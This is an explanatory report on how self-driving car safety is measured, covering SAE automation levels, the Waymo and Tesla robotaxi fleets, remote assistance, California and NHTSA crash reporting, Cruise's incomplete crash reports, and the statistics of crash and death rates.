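# Self-Driving Car Safety: How It Is Measured and Whether Imitating Human Drivers Limits It

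## What is a self-driving car, and what would make it safe?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that uses sensors and computers to steer, accelerate and brake in traffic. People use the phrase both for driverless taxis and for private cars whose owners must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers distinguish the two using terms from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering association SAE International. The standard advises against using the term "self-driving".

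### Levels of automation

The standard defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination. Six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how a person and the automation divide this task. The safety debate is mostly about Levels 2 and 4.

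At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed continuously, while a person supervises and remains the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, gives General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" in privately owned cars also needs constant supervision, despite its name. Supervised driving has its own hazard, because watching a machine is monotonous and the driver's attention drifts.

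At Level 4, the system does all the driving under stated conditions. If a computing module fails or the car reaches the limit of those conditions, the system must bring the car to a stable stop, outside the moving lanes where possible, without help from anyone inside. The standard calls this a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, which is very rare on the road, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, but none exists. The levels don't cover automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment.

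SAE International assigns the levels by the roles that designers intended for the human and the driving system, not by how well either performs. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is therefore still the driver, and a Level 4 car remains Level 4 even if it drives badly.

The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather in which a system is designed to drive. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away along one prescribed route. A safety record means little without its domain, because the record of a fleet that has never driven in snow is not evidence of how safely it would drive in snow.

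### Driverless services in late 2026

A car is driverless when it is empty or everyone in it is a passenger. The largest driverless service in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October, with 15 more on its list. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cites a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, almost all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin.

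California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures on the use of self-driving cars. Hubbard (2026) used that data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to count 1.53 million Waymo rides in the state in September. Nearly half of the miles from July to September were driven without a rider. Those empty miles affect safety statistics because the car can still hit someone, but it has no occupants who could be hurt.

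Tesla is growing quickly from a much smaller base. In early September it announced that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes supervised driving. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo driverless vehicles on the Texas register in mid-November, but notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

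About half of Tesla's Texas vehicles are Cybercabs, two-seaters that entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so no occupant could take over. Also on 3 September, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal vehicle standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox runs a smaller American service, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

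### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. In the classic design, the car responds in five steps.

The first step is *sensing*. Cameras record light, and many cars also have lidar (laser ranging) and radar, which measure distance or speed directly. How much these extra sensors contribute to safety is disputed. *Perception* software then turns the raw data into a list of objects. For example, it identifies a cluster of pixels and laser returns as a person, estimates their position, and compares successive moments to estimate their speed and direction. *Prediction* software estimates what those objects will do over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible futures, such as the pedestrian walking on, stopping or stepping back, and gives each a probability.

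*Planning* then compares paths the car could take. Braking hard in its lane may avoid the pedestrian in every predicted future, while swerving left may avoid them but hit an oncoming cyclist. The planner scores each path on collision risk, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and selects one. *Control* converts the selected path into brake pressure and steering angle. The loop repeats many times a second, so the plan changes almost at once if the pedestrian stops halfway.

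The time the first pass takes can determine whether the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, takes another 8.9 metres, so the car stops more than five metres short of the pedestrian. If the delay is a second and a half, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 20 mph.

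An error at any step passes to the next. If perception labels the pedestrian a signpost, prediction will forecast that it stays still, and the planner will drive on. Some newer systems replace the separate steps with one learned model that turns sensor input into a planned path, though the model must still perform the same functions internally.

### The human driver as teacher and as yardstick

Programmers wrote many of the early rules for these steps by hand. Machine learning now does much of this work, and two methods matter most for this report.

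Imitation learning trains a driving system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. If the system is shown thousands of cases in which someone stepped into the road and the driver braked, it learns to brake in similar cases.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. The reward might add points for progress and subtract many for a collision. The system learns whatever behaviour scores well, even if no person has ever driven that way.

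In imitation learning, a car learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. The usual test of an automated fleet is whether it crashes less often than human drivers do. These two groups of drivers can differ, because a company can leave drunk, drowsy and reckless drivers out of its training recordings, while a city's crash records include them. A car could therefore be safer than the average human driver just by copying the better ones, but whether it could also be safer than those better drivers is a separate question.

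### Remote help

A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person elsewhere. SAE International's standard distinguishes two forms of help. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the automation does all the driving. In the standard's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag, and tells the car that it may proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, which does not count as automation.

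Waymo says it uses only the advisory kind. *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond to the car's requests with advice that the system can reject. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, a ratio that would be impossible if they were driving the cars. Certain US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but Waymo told a senator that it had never used this in on-road service, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla, by contrast, told the same senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

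The senator was Edward Markey, whose staff questioned seven companies and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. But Hubbard counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops for Waymo in the California regulator's data from July to September 2026, or about one every 200 miles.

Remote workers' advice can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The car could reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman (2026), an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that the line between advising and driving is largely irrelevant, because the robotaxi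 and its remote assistant need to be acceptably safe together. Crash statistics already cover both. They count a mile as driverless when no driver or monitor is in the car, so the results include any help or harm from remote staff.

### Crash rates and the ladder of severity

A crash rate divides crashes by distance. For an automated fleet, the usual measure is the number of its vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity per million miles driven. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles, and national totals often give only crashes. Waymo calculates that the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, based on 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower number would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as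 it is.

Severity changes the figure far more. The table shows Waymo's own rates at each rung, from the lightest touch upward.

| Severity | What counts | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Any touch, however minor | 6.0 | Hubbard: California, July–September 2026 |
| Police-reported | A crash that a person would normally report to the police | About 1.3 | Calculated from IIHS counts: four cities, 2021–2024 |
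| Any injury | At least one person reportedly hurt, in or outside the car | 0.67 | Waymo: all areas, to June 2026 |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opens in any vehicle involved | 0.29 | Waymo: all areas, to June 2026 |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | Waymo: all areas, to June 2026 |
| Death | At least one person dies | No separate rate; part of the row above | Waymo |

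The rows cover different places and years, so the ratios between them are only rough. The categories also overlap, since an airbag can open without anyone being hurt. But the rate still falls several hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, so a "crash rate" in a headline is hard to interpret unless you know which category it covers.

Light contacts happen often enough to give firm numbers, but many are scrapes that no human driver would report, and IIHS estimates that around half of all human crashes go unreported. Serious injuries and deaths matter most and are better recorded, but there are very few of them. Waymo's rate of 0.01 per million miles corresponds to about three crashes in 271 million miles.

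### Three meanings of "safe"

In public debate, "safe" most often means that self-driving cars crash less, on average, than human drivers do. Crash rates can test this claim, and Waymo supports it by citing 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Waymo does not treat that figure as proof that the cars are safe enough to release.

The company bases that decision on a different idea, the absence of unreasonable risk. Before the software goes on the road, the developer assembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is fit to drive without a person. By this standard, a known flaw can be unacceptable even if the average crash rate is good. If a fault made Waymo's cars misread one type of roadworks and caused one extra injury crash every ten million miles, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still far below the human figure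 of 3.77 on the same page. But a company that knew of the fault and kept driving through such roadworks would be exposing people to an avoidable risk. The weakness of a safety case is that it relies on the developer to identify the right hazards and to judge what risk is reasonable.

"Safe" can also mean lawful and predictable. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers rely on a car to stop at a red light, wait behind a school bus and not brake hard for no visible reason. The illegal pass of the school bus was unsafe in this sense, but such a pass doesn't count toward a crash rate unless the car hits something. Human drivers are a doubtful guide to lawful driving because many of them speed and roll through stop signs. A system that copied careful drivers who habitually speed might crash less than the average person but still break the law every day.

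## What do disengagement and crash reports record?

For about a decade, a widely quoted measure of progress in self-driving was the number of miles a company's test cars drove per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the test driver or the system switches the automation off during testing. The figures came from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and for commercial service. Every company with a testing permit filed a yearly report of how far its cars had driven in autonomous mode, when the automation had disengaged, and why.

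According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a switch-off counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car with nobody at the wheel, a switch-off counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

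Every year, journalists used the mileage and disengagement counts published by the DMV to rank companies by miles per disengagement, which seemed to show how long a car could drive without help. The ranking covered only testing, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they needed to offer paid driverless rides. Waymo's commercial service was therefore missing from it.

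### Why the safer fleet can score worse

Companies largely decided for themselves which disengagements counted as "required". If a test driver brakes for a child near the kerb, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have braked too. A company could replay the moment in simulation, conclude that the car would have handled it safely, and leave the disengagement out of the count. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

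Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 test miles on the same streets, and each encounters 100 situations in which a careful test driver would have doubts.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful situations | 100 | 100 |
| Situations that end in a crash if nobody takes over | 10 | 20 |
| Times the test driver takes over | 100 | 20 |
| Actual crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 5,000 |

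Fleet A has better software and more cautious drivers, who take over every time. Fleet B's drivers wait to see what the car will do. They take over in 18 of the 20 dangerous situations and in two harmless ones, and have two crashes. Fleet B looks five times as good as Fleet A in the ranking.

The choice of roads can have the same effect. If Fleet A moved to quiet suburbs where doubtful situations were a fifth as common, its drivers would take control 20 times and its score would also rise to 5,000, with no change to the software.

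The count also gives every disengagement equal weight. In October 2021, a test car from the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, the software had mistaken a trivial rounding error for evidence that the car was in the wrong place. In a ranking by miles per disengagement, that shutdown counts the same as a driver taking over as a precaution.

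### What California collects instead

California abolished disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports mixed failures with precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's criticism is sound, though the change also suited the companies, which had lobbied against extending the reports.

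Companies must now report their mileage and three kinds of event every month. The first is a system failure, a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably. Companies must report every time a test driver takes over because of one, and the California DMV no longer lets them leave out cases based on simulation results. But they still have to decide whether it counts as a malfunction when the software works as designed but chooses a dangerous path.

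Braking counts as hard when a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report must state how the car's software classified what it was braking for, and one of the options is "no recognized object". Needless braking can lead other drivers to hit the car from behind. The California State Assembly cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

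The third event is an immobilisation, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person retrieves or drives it. The DMV had previously learned of these stops from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The new rule would not cover many such stops, because a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not meet the definition.

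The requirement to file these reports began 120 days after the rules took effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest. Companies must also send the DMV a copy of every federal crash report about a crash in California, whichever permit they hold.

### The federal crash order

Those federal reports are filed under the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It requires listed manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes so that the agency can find defects and order recalls. It covers Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (ADS), the regulators' term for Levels 3 to 5.

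NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car can be involved without touching anything. For example, when it brakes sharply and the two cars behind it collide, it is involved if its braking contributed to the collision or someone alleges that it did. The automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This window includes crashes in which the system handed back control one second before impact, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

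NHTSA loosened the order in the current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that some had speculated the new administration would repeal it. The table draws on the order and on NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which compares the old and new rules.

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
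|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, Levels 3–5 only |
| Other property damage, Levels 3–5 only | Monthly, any amount | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

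NHTSA argues that little was lost by giving companies five days to report a crash instead of one. The one-day deadline had forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often began its own follow-up several days later. The $1,000 damage threshold affects the statistics more. If a human driver bumped a waiting robotaxi and did $600 of damage, the crash was reportable in May 2025 but not in July. A fall in monthly reports after the amendment is therefore weak evidence that the cars improved.

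In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew its approval to collect the reports for another three years. The order runs until April 2028, and a company that fails to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. If NHTSA rescinds the order early, California requires companies to keep sending the state the same reports.

Level 2 crash counts are not comparable with those for driverless cars. If a Level 2 car wrecks a parked vehicle, the company need not report it unless an airbag opens or someone is hurt. A company also has to report a crash only once it learns of it. A robotaxi operator usually knows at once, but the maker of a privately owned car may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not. Tesla filed the most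 reports in the data that Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) analysed in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, but that ranking alone cannot show whose system is more dangerous.

### From filings to crashes

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, which have more rows than there were crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, began with 3,773 filings on automated driving systems from 2021 to August 2026. Jang removed 437 earlier versions of reports, 305 reports of crashes that happened in car parks or where the automation was not confirmed to be on, and 363 duplicate reports of the same crash, such as those from Cruise and its owner General Motors. That left 2,668 incidents, so counting the raw rows would have given a total 41% too high. The 2025 amendment lets one company report on behalf of all those involved, which should reduce the duplication.

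Companies also fill in the form differently. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who selected only "None" for the years 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might conclude that Cruise's driverless cars had hardly ever crashed.

A tow is a less reliable sign of serious damage for a robotaxi than for a human-driven car. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party did. The automated car had usually been hit while stationary, so damage alone does not explain the gap. Jang attributes it to operators towing any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

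The most informative field is the narrative, the company's short account of what happened. The company may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. NHTSA withholds the text while it considers the request, so a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist at 12 mph but not who had the right of way.

Published narratives have gaps too. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the form's other fields. In at least 46% of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the narrative did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model recognised this in only seven. Jang thinks the model's answers reflected the operators' framing, although some misses may be ordinary reading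 errors.

The largest omission is distance. The SGO doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, but no one can judge that number without the mileage. A fleet with 100 crashes in ten million miles has half the crash rate of a fleet with 20 crashes in one million, even though NHTSA's files show five times as many crashes for it. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. California's new monthly reports should help fill the gap for other companies, but only for driving in that state.

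### Police and insurance records

Most figures for human drivers come from police records. Drivers must generally report a crash that injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, depending on the state, though many don't. The SGO now uses a similar damage threshold, but IIHS points out that companies still have more reason to report, because they risk penalties and because a light knock can break an expensive sensor. When IIHS sorted the SGO reports, it judged that only about a fifth described crashes that a person would have reported to the police. The researchers read the narratives one at a time, a method that *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

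One advantage of police records is that an officer at the scene can question both sides and look for witnesses, whereas an SGO report is one party's account.

People file third-party liability insurance claims when they hold the other side responsible for a crash, so these claims come closer to measuring blame than a count of crashes does. They can also include collisions that nobody reported to the police. But claims take time to settle, insurers seldom publish them, and two drivers who each pay for their own dents file no claim.

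### What Cruise left out

All company reporting depends on the company being candid, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was not. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, got stuck at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it considered too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

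On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then moved off, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for 20 feet.

The hit-and-run driver largely caused the first impact, but the dragging was a failure of the automation, and regulators were not properly told about it. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the full video. Cruise's first SGO reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

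The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and the company never regained them. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business late that year.

Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet size, operating hours or service area without withdrawing its permit, and it can demand video and sensor data after a crash. But the recording that every car must keep covers the 30 seconds before a collision, so it would not have covered the Cruise car dragging the pedestrian afterwards.

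## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safe?

A rate calculated from a few crashes can mislead, even when the mileage is known, because luck has a large effect on small numbers. A fleet that has driven 100,000 miles without a crash may be very safe, or it may be an ordinary fleet that hasn't had its first crash yet. The number of miles needed to tell the difference depends on how rare the type of crash is and how far the cars' crash rate is from that of human drivers.

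### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet's true rate is r crashes per mile and it drives n miles, it will have m = r × n crashes on average. The probability of exactly k crashes is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. A fleet that averages three crashes over some distance will have exactly three only 22% of the time. It will have none 5% of the time and six or more 8% of the time.

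For zero crashes the formula shrinks to e^(−m). Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n miles without a crash give 95% confidence that the true crash rate is below 3/n per mile. If the rate were higher, a car would drive that far without a crash less than 5% of the time. Three million crash-free miles are therefore evidence that the rate is below one crash per million miles, but not that it is zero.

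### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

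The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the distance to 291 million miles. The objection is correct, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent events. But a fleet's record is a count of crashed vehicles, and counting vehicles instead of crashes gives a higher human rate, so the required distance is shorter.

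Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over five billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the cars 43. The typical random variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average, or about 6.6 for the cars, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to pass a 95% test. But half the time, chance would push the cars' count above 43 and they would fail the test.

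To give the cars an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock use this formula, in which h is the human rate and c the cars' rate:

n = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − c))²

The 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and the 0.842 sets the 80% chance of success. The result is 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the rates is squared, smaller improvements take many more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

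| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

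Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They also called their own mileage estimates optimistic, because they had treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known. The rate changes over time, and had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

RAND's estimates in years are now out of date. Waymo drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, which would have taken RAND's imaginary fleet more than four years. Waymo's total now exceeds every distance in the injury and crash columns. But it drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, so RAND's point about proof before release still holds.

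### Waymo's three serious crashes

Large improvements are much easier to detect. Waymo puts the human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles in the areas where it operates. At that rate, we would expect 57 such crashes over 271.3 million miles, but Waymo's cars had about three. If the cars crashed at the human rate, the chance of three or fewer would be under one in a hundred billion billion.

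Waymo's count of three crashes gives a 95% Poisson interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the fleet's true average over this distance. Even 8.8 is less than a sixth of 57, so luck can't explain the gap.

Errors in the data are a more serious concern. The benchmark could be too high, although it would have to be more than six times too high to erase the difference. Some serious crashes could also be missing, because Waymo classifies crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" until it obtains the report. Two more serious crashes would raise Waymo's rate by two-thirds, but the total of five would still be far below 57.

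Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from the crash count of the smaller fleet, so Waymo's sample isn't too small just because Americans drive trillions of miles each year. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier dataset of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Human drivers would have been expected to have 117 over the same distance. The difference would have been statistically significant even if the human rate had come from only ten million miles of driving. Beyond 100 million human miles, more human data barely changed the margin of error.

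### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Tesla had a far shorter record in July 2026. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice-president of AI software, told investors that this record showed cameras alone were enough for safe driving.

At the national human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, a fleet of ordinary human drivers would average 1.25 crashed vehicles over 380,000 miles. The chance that it would have none is e^(−1.25), or about 29%. By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 7.9 per million, more than twice the human rate. Tesla would have needed about 910,000 such miles to show that its rate was below 3.3.

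The national rate is only a rough guide, since crashes are more frequent on city streets than on the average American road. At five crashed vehicles per million miles, the chance of having no crashes would fall to 15%. But Elluswamy acknowledged that other road users had hit Tesla's stationary cars. The human rate includes such crashes if the police record them, so treating Tesla's count as zero favors the company.

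The record is even less informative about severe crashes. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would cover 380,000 miles without such a crash 92% of the time. Elluswamy's figures covered too few miles to support or refute his claim about cameras.

### What is known about deaths

At least three people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash, which happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Waymo says that an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a human driver in an SUV hit them at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five.

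In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. The third death was in Dallas on 7 August 2026, when an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that the Waymo was in the opposite lane.

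None of these accounts describes a Waymo driving into someone, but that doesn't settle who was at fault in Tempe, which depends partly on how the Waymo was braking. A comparison with human drivers has to include these deaths, because the death rate for human drivers also includes people killed in crashes that somebody else caused.

Two of the three deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Over that distance, a fleet with RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would average about three deaths, and would have two or fewer 43% of the time. Waymo's true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice it. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Counting the Dallas crash, its cars would have to reach a total of about 710 million miles without a fourth death to show a rate below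 1.09. At the pace of early 2026, they would reach that total in the second half of 2028.

The serious-injury figures make it likely that deaths are rarer too, though perhaps not by as much. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of Waymo's three crashes in the category of serious injury or worse. Among human drivers, deaths are a much smaller share, since the national death rate is about a twentieth of Waymo's benchmark for that category. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern. But if the automation prevents most of the crashes it could cause, other people will cause most of those that remain, sometimes at very high speed.

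### Do old miles count for new software?

The calculations so far treat Waymo's fleet as a single driver with a constant crash rate, although its miles span years of software updates. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that the human driving population changes gradually, whereas each software release changes the risk abruptly. A bad update could also put the same fault in thousands of cars at once. Their crashes would then not be independent, so the Poisson interval would be too narrow.

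Waymo defends pooling data from different software releases by arguing that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. It adds that most of the miles are recent and that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' emergency-braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the cars have reduced crashes so far, but it does not establish that the latest release is safe. Waymo says it uses tests before release to determine that.

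Waymo's published totals allow a rough check on its newer software. Its data through December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and implied about three serious crashes. By June 2026, the fleet had driven another 100 million miles and the count was still about three. The fleet therefore seems to have had no new serious crashes in those six months. At the human benchmark rate, it would have had about 20. By the rule of three, its rate in that period was below 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the benchmark. Police reports that Waymo had not yet obtained could change this result.

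Checking a single release is harder. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. The fleet was driving nearly four million miles a week in early 2026, so it would have about five injury crashes a week instead of 2.6, and analysts would probably notice within a month. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, analysts would need more than four years at that mileage to detect the change by the same standard. A company therefore has to watch minor crashes for early signs of trouble, even though they are an imperfect guide to severe ones.

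### Do miles in one city count for another?

The amount of evidence also varies widely by city, which Waymo's combined result doesn't show. The table applies each city's human benchmark to the miles Waymo has driven there. The crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Serious crashes predicted | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
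|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 32.1 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo's record in Atlanta doesn't by itself show that it is safer than human drivers there, because human drivers would do as well 15% of the time. Anyone who believes that it is safer in Atlanta is relying partly on its record elsewhere. That is reasonable to the extent that the software is the same and the streets, traffic and weather are similar.

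Jang tested how well results carry over between cities, using 648 Waymo crashes of all severities from June 2025 to April 2026. Estimated rates ranged from 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. A single average from three cities predicted the fourth badly, and models that allowed for differences between cities did much better. Jang also used an insurance method that blends each city's own rate with the overall average. It gave Phoenix's own rate a weight of 0.46 and Austin's a weight of 0.12, which lowered Austin's estimate to 6.1.

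Some of that variation comes from Jang's mileage estimates. Jang divided Waymo's miles among the cities according to each city's share of the total up to December 2025, which underestimates mileage where the service was growing quickly. This gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period. Waymo's figures show 10.3 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true Austin rate was probably much lower than 10.2. Waymo's injury crash rates vary less between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

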